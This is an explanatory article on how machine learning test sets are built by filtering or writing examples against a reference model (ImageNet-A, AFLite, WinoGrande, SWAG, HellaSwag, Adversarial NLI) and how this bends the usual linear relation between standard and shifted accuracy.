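# Test Sets Filtered Against a Reference Model and Their Nonlinear Accuracy Trends

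## Shifted test sets and the straight line they usually produce

To build some machine learning test sets, researchers take a model that does well on ordinary tests and keep only the examples it gets wrong, such as photographs it misidentifies or sentences it misreads. The best-known are ImageNet-A, a set of photographs, and Adversarial NLI, a set of sentence pairs. Researchers use these sets to measure robustness, or how well a model works on material unlike what it learned from. Models similar to the original one score close to zero, while models that are only somewhat better score far higher. This pattern is unusual, because scores normally change in a very regular way when researchers move a group of models from a familiar test to an unfamiliar one.

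### Classifiers, test sets and distribution shift

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories. Developers train it on labelled examples and then evaluate it on a test set, which consists of labelled examples they held back from training. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of test examples for which the classifier's highest-ranked category is the correct one. Top-5 accuracy is the percentage for which the correct category is among the five highest-ranked. "Accuracy" on its own usually means top-1.

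ImageNet is a large collection of web photographs, sorted into 1,000 categories of objects and animals with the help of paid online workers. It was the main benchmark for image classifiers through the 2010s, and researchers still use it. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), for example, uses its 50,000-image validation set as the ordinary test. CIFAR-10 is a smaller dataset with ten categories and very small images. Natural language inference is a text classification task in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "A woman is playing the cello on stage" implies "A woman is making music" but neither implies nor contradicts "Someone is listening to the woman."

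A test set from the same source as the training data measures how well a classifier will do on similar data. Distribution shift is a difference between the source of the training data and that of the data the model is later used on. For example, a new hospital may stain its tissue slides differently from the hospitals that supplied the training images, or a wildlife camera may be in a forest that isn't in the training photographs. Standard accuracy is accuracy on a test set that resembles the training data, and shifted accuracy is accuracy on a test set that differs from it.

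To study many models at once, researchers plot each model as a dot, with its accuracy on the standard test set on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the shifted test set on the vertical axis. A model that is equally accurate on both sets falls on the diagonal. Most models fall below it, and researchers study the pattern they form.

### The straight line

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they searched Flickr for pictures from a similar period. They then showed paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk grids of 48 candidates and asked them to pick the ones that belonged to a given category. The share of workers who picked an image is its selection frequency. The team sampled ten images per category so that the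 selection frequencies matched those of the original set, which gave 10,000 images now known as ImageNet-V2. The new CIFAR-10 set has 2,000 images.

If the copies had been perfect, every model would have scored about the same as before. Instead accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The models nevertheless kept almost exactly the same ranking, and two formulas summarised their new scores:

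- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

The table gives some of the models that Recht and colleagues measured, with the value of the relevant formula in the last column.

| Test | Model | Original | New | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best model) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 89.4% |
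| CIFAR-10 | Random features (older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 72.0% |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best model) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.5% |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors (older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 18.8% |

Both slopes are greater than 1, so each point of accuracy gained on the old test came with a gain of more than a point on the new one. This is evidence against the idea that accuracy dropped because a decade of tuning had fitted models to the particular images in the old test sets. Later models had more opportunity for such tuning, so their gains should have been smaller on new images. Recht and colleagues' leading hypothesis was that the new images were slightly harder because of small differences in how people had chosen them. They noted that the data could not exclude a kind of over-tuning that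 lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount.

The straight line found with two carefully copied test sets might not have held for other kinds of shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) therefore tested a much wider range, including satellite images from later years, wildlife photographs from new cameras and pictures with artificial fog. They trained more than 3,000 models, including nearest-neighbour classifiers and other methods that predate deep learning. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. A value of 1 would put every model exactly on the line. R² was 0.996 over 219 models for ImageNet-V2 and 0.984 over 162 models for the satellite images. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but rarely off it.

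Existing theory did not predict this linear trend. It limits how far standard and shifted accuracy can differ, but the limit loosens as the shift grows, so two models with equal standard accuracy could have very different shifted accuracy. This happened in a few cases. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% standard accuracy had shifted accuracy ranging from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. When they added plain random noise to CIFAR-10 images, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. Giving the noise the same statistical structure as the images raised the R² to 0.93.

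These results come from the image classifiers available in 2019 and 2021, and later work found trends that curve or fall. *Accuracy on the Curve* (Liang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) measured curved trends where a shift changes the mix of common and rare subgroups. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) and *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found falling trends in several real datasets. A frequent cause is a shortcut, such as a background that accompanies one category in training and another in the shifted set. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that the line can rise over a whole test set even when the better models do worse on large subsets of it.

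Accuracy on shifted test sets still usually follows a straight line when plotted against standard accuracy. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* finds this pattern in most of the leading shifted datasets and treats it as a defect, because a test that penalized models for relying on shortcuts should not produce it. *CNS-Bench* (2025), an image benchmark, removes the linear effect of standard accuracy before testing whether larger models are more robust.

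### The probit scale

The last row of the table shows a weakness in the ImageNet formula, which predicts 18.8% for the Fisher-vector model when the actual score was 24.1%. For any model below about 18% standard accuracy, the formula predicts a negative score. Accuracy must lie between 0 and 100%, but any sloping straight line on ordinary axes eventually leaves that range.

The usual remedy is to plot the probit of each accuracy on both axes. The probit, written Φ⁻¹(accuracy), is the point on the horizontal axis of a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Because the range from 0 to 100% now extends from minus infinity to plus infinity, a straight line can continue indefinitely without predicting an accuracy below 0% or above 100%.

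A straight line also fits better on probit axes. Extending the line through PNASNet and AlexNet down to the Fisher-vector model gives 21.1% on ordinary axes and 25.3% on probit axes, which is closer to the measured 24.1%. Recht and colleagues found the same improvement across all their ImageNet models, whose accuracies ranged from 21% to 83%, and Miller and colleagues used probit axes throughout. The logit, log(p/(1 − p)) for an accuracy p, stretches the axes in a similar way and gives similar results.

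So "linear" in this literature usually means linear after the axes are stretched, as Teney and colleagues point out, and a claim that a plot bends should say which scale its axes use. The choice of scale matters most for models with accuracy close to zero. On the probit scale, the step from 0.5% to 2% is as long as the step from 50% to 70%, so differences too small to see on an ordinary plot become easy to see, and so does the random error in them.

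### Effective robustness

If standard accuracy predicts shifted accuracy this well, then high shifted accuracy is weak evidence of robustness, because the model may simply be a better classifier. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), which evaluated 204 ImageNet models, illustrates the problem with two hypothetical models. Model A falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted test, while model B falls from 90% to 76%. B scores one point higher on the shifted test, but it lost 14 points and A lost only 5, so Taori and colleagues would call A more robust.

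Comparing drops is still too crude, because ordinary models do not all drop by the same amount. In the CIFAR-10 rows of the table, the random-features model lost 12.5 points and the best model 2.9, yet both lie within two points of the same line. A fair comparison asks how each model did against what was normal for its standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues call this quantity effective robustness and define it as

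ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here f is the model, acc₁ its standard accuracy and acc₂ its shifted accuracy. The baseline function β gives the shifted accuracy that the trend of ordinary models predicts for a given standard accuracy. A model on the trend has effective robustness ρ = 0, and a model above it has positive ρ.

The ImageNet formula of Recht and colleagues can supply a baseline for the invented models. It gives β(80%) = 68.6% and β(90%) = 79.7%. Model A then has ρ = 75 − 68.6 = +6.4 points, and model B has ρ = 76 − 79.7 = −3.7 points. B has the higher shifted accuracy, but it does worse than expected for an ordinary model with the same original accuracy.

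Six points would be unusually high on ImageNet-V2. Among real models more accurate than ResNet-50, a widely used network with about 76% standard accuracy, the largest value Taori and colleagues recorded was 2.1 points. It came from a network trained on about 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of the usual 1,000. More data did not always help, and a network trained on 300 million images scored −0.23. Most techniques designed to improve robustness left models on or near the line.

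A technique can raise a model's effective robustness, ρ, while lowering its accuracy on both the standard and shifted test sets, so a positive ρ does not make a model useful. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much a technique changes the shifted accuracy of the model it modifies. On one set of video frames, models hardened against tiny malicious changes to images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points and an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

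The term "effective robustness" has also acquired a second meaning. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses it for shifted accuracy divided by standard accuracy, and warns that this differs from the earlier definition. The ratio still depends on standard accuracy. PNASNet gets 0.87 and AlexNet 0.78, though both are close to the same line.

The formula depends on β, which Taori and colleagues fitted on the logit scale using only the 78 models that used neither extra training data nor a special robustness technique. They cautioned that other shifts might follow other trends, and that the right baseline might depend on more than standard accuracy. If ordinary models do not fall on a line, subtracting the accuracy a line predicts gives a number that is hard to interpret.

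### Choosing which examples to keep

Selecting harder examples does not by itself make the trend nonlinear. Recht and colleagues drew three ImageNet test sets from a single pool of Flickr candidates, differing only in how often the workers had picked the images. Average accuracy was 2.1 points above the original test on the set of images picked most often, 3.2 points below on the set picked by at least 70% of workers, and 11.8 points below on the set whose selection frequencies matched the original's. The selection rule alone changed average accuracy by about 14 points, yet the models still fell close to a straight line on all three sets.

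In each case people chose which images to keep, and no classifier influenced the choice. Miller and colleagues' theoretical explanation for the line relies on this kind of independence. In their simplified mathematical setting, the line appears when the shift is independent of the models under test, but the relationship can become highly non-linear when an adversary who knows those models chooses the shift. Salaudeen and colleagues saw a related effect in real data. Random subsets of a shifted test set kept the strong correlation between standard and shifted accuracy, but the correlation was near zero on subsets made of the examples that models most often misclassified.

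ImageNet-A goes further. It consists of photographs selected because one particular network failed on them, and that network is also one of the models on the plot. How does this selection affect the line?

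## Filtering a pool of examples with a reference model

To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, gathered a large collection of photographs and deleted those that a standard network could identify. The original collection is the candidate pool. The network whose mistakes decide which photographs stay is the reference model, which some papers call the adversary. Adversarial filtering means removing from an existing pool the examples that a reference model answers correctly or that are easy for it. Filtered accuracy is accuracy on the examples that remain. Designers of text datasets also filter, but usually with less strict rules.

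### Why designers remove easy examples

Cows in photographs often stand on green pasture, so a classifier may learn to predict "cow" from the grass. Hendrycks and colleagues use this example to explain spurious cues, which are features that accompany the right answer in a dataset but aren't what makes it right. If the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, the grass helps on the test too, and the classifier's accuracy overstates how well it recognises cows.

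Text has the same problem. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, measured it on SNLI, a large natural language inference dataset in which the task is to say how two sentences relate. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to answer after reading only the second sentence of each pair. RoBERTa was right 72.0% of the time, though a model that reads only one sentence should do little better than guess among the three answers. The people who wrote the sentences had left patterns in their wording, called annotation artifacts, that gave the answers away.

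Designers who search for cues one at a time will only find the ones they think of. Filtering needs no list of cues, because removing every example that a good model gets right also removes those it solved through a cue. The drawback is that the filter depends only on whether the answer was right, so it removes an image of a cow that the model recognised by its head and legs as well as one that it guessed from the grass.

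### Building ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, aiming for a set in which any mistake would be a serious one. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle reveals much more about a classifier's faults than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They also avoided rare categories, categories whose appearance had changed since 2012 (such as "iPod"), common backdrops (such as "valley") and overlapping categories (such as "bee" and "honeycomb").

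The images for each category came from iNaturalist, where people post sightings of animals and plants, from the photo-sharing site Flickr and from the search engine DuckDuckGo. The labels came from users' tags. ImageNet's original test set would have been too small a pool, because filtering would have left some categories with no images.

The reference model was ResNet-50, which they picked because so many people use it. They used two versions. One had trained on all 1,000 categories and then received further training on the chosen 200. The other had trained on all 1,000, and the team simply ignored its outputs for the other 800. Each network classified ten crops of every photograph, and the team applied two rules:

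- If either network classified any crop correctly, they deleted the photograph.
- If either network gave the correct category a confidence above 15%, they deleted the photograph.

The confidence rule removes near misses. Suppose a network gives "dragonfly" 20% and "mantis" 40% for a picture of a dragonfly. The answer is wrong, but a slightly better network might get it right, and the rule deletes the picture.

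Some mistakes, such as confusing Persian cats with lynxes, were far more common than others. The team therefore made a shortlist in which each pairing of a true category with a wrong answer appeared at most 15 times.

Graduate students then spent several months picking the final images by hand. They memorised the categories so that they could reject any photograph that showed more than one of them. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a thesis by one of the dataset's creators, explains that the aim was a single, recognisable instance of the category in each image. Checking by hand is especially important after this kind of filter. If a user tagged a picture "dragonfly" and it contains no dragonfly, the networks will almost certainly fail to predict "dragonfly", so mislabelled pictures are more likely to pass the filter than correctly labelled ones.

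The dragonfly category shows how much each stage removed:

| Stage | Dragonfly images | Share of download |
|---|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 | 100% |
| After the ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 | 11.0% |
| After the cap on each confusion | 1,452 | 1.8% |
| After selection by hand | 80 | 0.1% |

Each wrong answer could account for at most 15 images, so the 1,452 shortlisted photographs must cover at least 97 different wrong answers. Labour was the main limit on the last cut, as Hendrycks and colleagues say they could have selected hundreds more dragonfly images with more time. The finished set has 7,500 images, an average of 37.5 per category.

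Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students would classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on normal ImageNet photographs of the same 200 categories, so the students would do about as well on the filtered images as networks do on normal ones. The students had memorised the categories, and an untrained person might do worse.

ImageNet-A differs from ImageNet both in its filtering and in the websites its photographs come from. Hendrycks and colleagues measured the overall difference with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of two image collections. The distance between ImageNet's validation and test sets is about 1, and the distance from either of them to ImageNet-A is about 50. The distance of 50 reflects both the new sources and the filter.

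The same paper introduced ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 images that show things outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories but that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of those categories with high confidence. It tests whether a classifier has low confidence on unfamiliar images, as it should.

### AFLite

AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", removes the examples that simple classifiers predict correctly most often. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to build a test of common sense. The test's questions imitate the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" is the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. Language models had reached about 90% on a version of the challenge, and Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected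 that spurious cues explained part of that score.

AFLite works on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent each example. It has five steps:

1. Train a network on a small part of the dataset, set that part aside, and use the network to compute an embedding for every other example.
2. Draw many random subsets of the remaining examples. On each subset, train a linear classifier, a simple model that bases its answer on a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. Use it to predict the answers to all the examples outside its subset.
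3. Give each example i a predictability score:
 p(i) = correct predictions of i ÷ all predictions of i
4. Remove the k examples with the highest scores, but only if their scores are at least a threshold τ.
5. Return to step 2 with the examples that are left. Stop when fewer than k examples reach the threshold, or when the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

For WinoGrande, crowd workers wrote 77,000 questions in pairs, and other workers judged 53,000 of them valid. Sakaguchi and colleagues used 6,000 of these to train RoBERTa and then discarded them, leaving 47,000 to filter. They set k = 500 and τ = 0.75, and in each round they trained 64 linear classifiers on 10,000 questions each. In the first round, about 50 classifiers had therefore not trained on a given question, and it became a candidate for removal if at least 38 of them answered it correctly. The final dataset has 12,282 questions.

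One pair that AFLite removed is about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored some blocks because "he found them exciting" or, in the other version, "dull". A model can solve both by matching the pleasant word to the thing the monkey liked. It is debatable whether this cue is spurious, since a person might reason similarly.

Le Bras and colleagues later gave AFLite a theoretical basis. They define the bias of a dataset S as the accuracy to expect from a classifier that trains on a random part of the embeddings and predicts the rest. If the held-out parts all have the same size, this equals the average predictability score:

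R(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ p(i), summed over all examples i in S

Here |S| is the number of examples. The ideal filter would find the subset of a given size with the smallest R, but there are far too many subsets to search. Removing the highest-scoring examples is a shortcut, and it has to proceed in rounds because each removal changes the classifiers' training data and therefore the scores of the remaining examples. The rounds make the filtered dataset harder. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with one model in a single pass, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the result, compared with 62.6% on an AFLite dataset of the same size.

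#### AFLite on ImageNet

Le Bras and colleagues also ran AFLite on ImageNet. They trained EfficientNet-B7, then one of the best image classifiers, on 20% of the training images and used it to compute embeddings for the rest. After filtering until 40% of ImageNet remained, they trained several networks on the filtered training images and tested them on a filtered validation set. For comparison, they trained networks on a random 40% of ImageNet.

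| Network | All of ImageNet | Random 40% | Filtered 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.4% | 78.8% | 63.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.3% | 69.6% | 50.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 80.6% | 71.0% | 53.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 68.9% | 50.1% |

The random sample separates the effect of filtering from the effect of having less training data. EfficientNet-B7 lost 20.9 points in total, but it also lost 5.6 points on the random 40%, so filtering accounts for about 15 points. For ResNet-50, it accounts for about 19. EfficientNet-B7 supplied the embeddings for the filter and was still the most accurate network after filtering.

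#### Does AFLite remove spurious cues?

Le Bras and colleagues tested this first on artificial data with a planted cue. They arranged points of two classes in concentric circles, which a linear classifier cannot separate, and gave 75% of the points extra numbers that revealed their class. In one version, AFLite removed most of the cue and left the real task largely intact. Filtering reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 74.3% to 52.4%, close to guessing, while a more flexible classifier that could learn the circles fell only from 89.9% to 82.5%.

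The evidence on SNLI is more mixed. The accuracy of the RoBERTa version that read only the second sentence fell from 72.0% to 48.5% after filtering, so the filter had removed many of the giveaway patterns. But human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may discard examples that are easy for legitimate reasons.

Training on filtered data is another test, because a model that has seen fewer spurious cues should rely on them less. HANS is a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead models that judge by overlapping words. On one part of it, RoBERTa scored 94.1% after training on 182,000 filtered SNLI pairs, 88.4% after training on all 550,000 pairs, and 56.6% after training on a random 182,000. On some other language tests, training on the full dataset worked better. The benefit was small for images. EfficientNet-B7 scored 10.4% on ImageNet-A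 after training on the filtered 40% of ImageNet, 8.5% with a random 40%, and 20.6% with the full dataset.

One WinoGrande result is harder to reconcile with the idea that AFLite removes mainly spurious cues. Sakaguchi and colleagues released about 31,000 of the removed questions as extra training material. When RoBERTa's training included these, it scored 79.1% on the filtered test questions, while people scored 94.0%. When RoBERTa trained only on the 9,248 filtered training questions, it scored at chance level, which is 50% for two options. Training on 10,234 questions from the unfiltered set was enough for 74.7%, so the small number of questions does not explain the chance-level score. Either the model learned something useful about the task from the removed questions, or the filtered test questions still contained some of the same cues.

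A Winograd question is meant to have a twin in which one changed word reverses the answer, so that a model cannot succeed by always preferring the same noun. AFLite also damaged this structure by sometimes removing only one twin. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the remaining questions have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) says slightly more than half. It also says that many of the remaining sentences do not meet the criteria for Winograd schemas.

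### Replacing the wrong answers

Designers can make a multiple-choice test harder by keeping every question and changing the wrong answers. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) did this with captions from videos. Each question gives one caption and the start of the next, and the model chooses among four endings. In one question, a woman takes a seat at a piano on stage. The right ending is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", and one of the wrong endings is that she "sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll".

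The right ending comes from the real caption. If people had written the wrong endings, they might have left annotation artifacts, so Zellers and colleagues had a language model generate 1,023 endings for each question. They then filtered these endings because machine-written text has its own telltale style. Each question used nine of its 1,023 generated endings at a time. In each round, the team trained a classifier on 80% of the questions to tell real endings from generated ones. In the other 20%, they found generated endings that the classifier scored below the real one and replaced up to two per question with endings it scored higher. They repeated this with new random splits until the classifier stopped getting worse.

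Their classifier combined four small models that used features such as sentence length, word choice and the probability a language model assigned to the text. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to close to chance. Crowd workers then checked the endings and removed those that were as good as the real one. The dataset has 113,000 questions. People scored 88%, and the best model Zellers and colleagues tested scored 59.2%.

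Within months BERT, a much stronger language model, scored over 86%. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reports that BERT still scored 74.8% when shown only the four endings, without the first caption. The original filter had removed the patterns in the endings that its small models could detect, but BERT could detect others.

Even when the team used BERT itself as the filter, BERT's accuracy on endings from the original language model never fell below about 75%, however many rounds they ran. The pool had too few convincing endings to replace the bad ones. When the team generated new endings with GPT, a better language model, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four endings. A filter can only choose from its pool, so a strong reference model is not enough if the pool contains few examples that the model gets wrong.

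HellaSwag uses GPT to generate wrong endings and BERT to filter them. Its passages come from video captions and WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. For the WikiHow passages, Zellers and colleagues chose two-sentence endings because longer text gave GPT more chances to make mistakes that people would notice. One wrong ending tells drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. With three-sentence endings, BERT also began to detect the mistakes, and its accuracy settled at about 50%, compared with 40% for two sentences.

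Human checking made the questions easier for the reference model again. On the video captions, BERT scored 25.5% right after filtering, but people scored only about 60% because many of the "wrong" endings were plausible. Workers replaced those endings over several rounds, which raised human accuracy to 94% and BERT's to about 52%. On the finished set of 70,000 questions, people score 95.6% and BERT scores 47.3%, the highest of the models Zellers and colleagues tested.

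### How the designs differ

These datasets all come from adversarial filtering, but their rules would not be expected to affect accuracy in the same way.

| Dataset | What the filter does | Filters training data? | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Keeps only the hardest images | No | Both networks fail on all ten crops, with at most 15% confidence in the right answer |
| WinoGrande | Removes the most predictable questions | Yes, but the removed questions are available for training | Fewer than 500 questions have scores of 0.75 or more |
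| ImageNet with AFLite | Removes the most predictable images | Yes | 40% of ImageNet remains |
| SWAG and HellaSwag | Replaces wrong answers that a model detects | Yes | The model's accuracy stops falling |

The meaning of a low score depends on whether the training data was filtered too. AFLite normally runs before the data is split into training and test sets, so the two sets still resemble each other and a low score does not come from distribution shift. ImageNet-A is only a test set, and the models tested on it are trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. When Hendrycks and colleagues further trained a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A, it still scored below 2% on the remaining 20%.

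Filtering the training data also makes it harder to isolate the effect of the test, because it changes the models themselves. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, avoided this by adapting AFLite to filter only the evaluation data. They trained the linear classifiers on the training examples and only scored the evaluation examples. They ran this version with 18 reference models, and in most cases the first round removed more than half of the evaluation examples.

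*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), which introduced a dataset of moral judgements, draws a hard test set and a normal test set from the same pool of examples, so comparing them does not involve a change of source, whereas comparing ImageNet with ImageNet-A does. Two small language models train on 80% of the examples and are tested on the other 20%, over five different splits. The examples with the highest average loss, a measure of how far a prediction is from the right answer, become the hard test set. A sample of the others becomes the normal test set, after a further check that people agree on the answers. The normal set is slightly easier than the original pool because the hardest examples have been removed.

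The filters differ most in strictness. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that text filters remove only the easiest examples, while theirs also removes examples of intermediate difficulty. WinoGrande can keep a question that the linear classifiers answer correctly 74% of the time, but ImageNet-A drops a photograph if even one of 20 predictions is correct. EfficientNet-B7 could therefore still score 63.5% on ImageNet after AFLite had filtered the dataset using that model's embeddings, whereas the two ResNet-50s that filtered ImageNet-A must score zero on the crops they classified. Even a ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch and did not use for filtering scored only 2.17% on ImageNet-A.

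## People writing examples to defeat a model

In adversarial collection, people write new examples until the reference model fails on them, so the test set isn't limited to an existing pool. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced ANLI, the best-known test set built this way.

### How writers built Adversarial NLI

The task is natural language inference. Each writer, a paid worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw a short passage and a target label of "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither. The writer had to produce a statement that fit this label but that the reference model would label differently. After each attempt, the writer saw the probability the model gave to each label. If the model chose a different label from the target, the writer explained why they thought it had failed. Otherwise they tried again, up to five times in the first round and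 ten times in later rounds.

In one case, the passage was a news report about a biker who was critically ill after hitting a lamppost, and the target label was "definitely correct". The writer wrote that the lamppost was stationary. The model predicted "neither", presumably because the report doesn't mention whether the lamppost was moving. The writer explained that lampposts don't usually move, and two other workers agreed with the target label.

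Writers could also "fool" the model by being wrong themselves, so two other workers checked every success. If both agreed with the writer, the example passed. If they split, a third broke the tie. If they agreed with each other but not with the writer, their label replaced the writer's and the example could only go into the training data. The development and test sets contain only confirmed successes, while the training data also includes statements that failed to fool the model. Writers earned a bonus for each confirmed success.

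Nie and colleagues ran three rounds. In the first, the reference model was BERT-Large, trained on SNLI and on MNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text. For the later rounds, they switched to the stronger RoBERTa-Large and also trained it on the fact-checking dataset FEVER and the examples from earlier rounds. They trained several copies of RoBERTa from different random starting points and picked one at random for each attempt, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy.

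| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | BERT-Large | RoBERTa-Large copies | RoBERTa-Large copies |
| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to articles |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Statements that fooled the model | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Confirmed by other people | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
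| Average attempts per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The slight rise in round 3 probably comes from the new kinds of passage, because the confirmed rate on Wikipedia passages alone fell further, to 6.9%.

### Scores in 2019 and now

The next table gives test accuracy for some of the models that Nie and colleagues trained. Chance level is 33%.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI |
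|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (round 1 reference) | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 86.7% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 90.8% |
| RoBERTa (round 2 reference) | + FEVER, round 1 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 90.9% |
| RoBERTa (round 3 reference) | + round 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% | 91.0% |
| RoBERTa | + round 3 | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |
| XLNet | All of the above | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 89.6% |

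With the same training data, RoBERTa was 4 points more accurate than BERT on MNLI and 48 points more accurate on round 1. BERT scored zero on round 1 because the test set kept only examples it got wrong, so the 48-point gap greatly exaggerates the difference between the models. RoBERTa scored below chance on the rounds written to fool it, until it was trained on examples from those rounds.

Even then, RoBERTa may have learned little about the task. Nie and colleagues trained a version on all the data but gave it only the statements, without the passages. It scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, within three points of the full model. The writers had left annotation artifacts of their own, which a model could learn from the ANLI training data. A statement-only version trained on just SNLI and MNLI scored at or below chance.

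Phang and colleagues later tested 18 models on the ANLI development sets after training them only on SNLI and MNLI. About half scored at chance on round 1, and the stronger ones scored well above it. On rounds 2 and 3, only the largest versions of DeBERTa, a successor to BERT and RoBERTa, scored clearly above chance. Phang and colleagues concluded that adversarial collection makes a test harder for every model, but that two datasets were too few to firmly establish whether it is unfair to the reference model.

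General-purpose language models have since improved a great deal on ANLI. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, could still cite GPT-3's score, barely above chance, as evidence that models were far from human performance. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) gives these averages over the three rounds:

| Model | ANLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6% | 80.7% |
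| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7% | 74.2% |

The GPT-4o scores include a correction for its tendency to favour certain answers. None of the three was among the strongest models of late 2026, so the best current scores are probably higher. After training on all the data, RoBERTa averaged 53.7% on ANLI and 91.0% on MNLI, a gap of 37 points. GPT-4o's gap is only 10 points, partly because its MNLI score is lower.

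The same paper also deleted all the nouns from the examples. GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI but only 26% on ANLI, which suggests that ANLI contains fewer cues that work without the sentences' content. Researchers still use ANLI. *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026), for instance, uses round 3 to study worked examples in language model prompts.

### Do people agree on the labels?

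Nie and colleagues measured agreement between the writers and the first two checkers with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.72, 0.69 and 0.68 for the three rounds, compared with 0.70 for SNLI. By this measure, ANLI's labels are about as reliable as those of an ordinary dataset. However, the figures cover only the development and test sets, which exclude every example that failed the check.

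In round 1, people other than the writers confirmed 62% of the statements that had apparently fooled the model, compared with only 49% in rounds 2 and 3. As the reference model improved, a larger share of its apparent mistakes were cases in which people disagreed or the writer was wrong.

A linguist who studied 500 development examples from each round flagged 3 to 4% as ambiguous or questionable. In one passage, Greg fills in a survey and gives all the information he feels comfortable giving. The statement is that he gave *some* of the information he felt comfortable giving, and the writer and both checkers labelled it "definitely incorrect". In everyday conversation "some" usually suggests "not all", but in logic "all" implies "some", so the model's answer of "definitely correct" is defensible. Another statement gives the ages of two films with the same title as 41 and 15, which was correct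 only in 2019.

### AdversarialQA and the retrained reference model

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, applied adversarial collection to reading comprehension, in which a model answers a question by picking out words from a passage. Their dataset, now known as AdversarialQA, contains 12,000 questions for each of three reference models, written to defeat that model. The reference models were the older network BiDAF and the stronger BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, all three trained on SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

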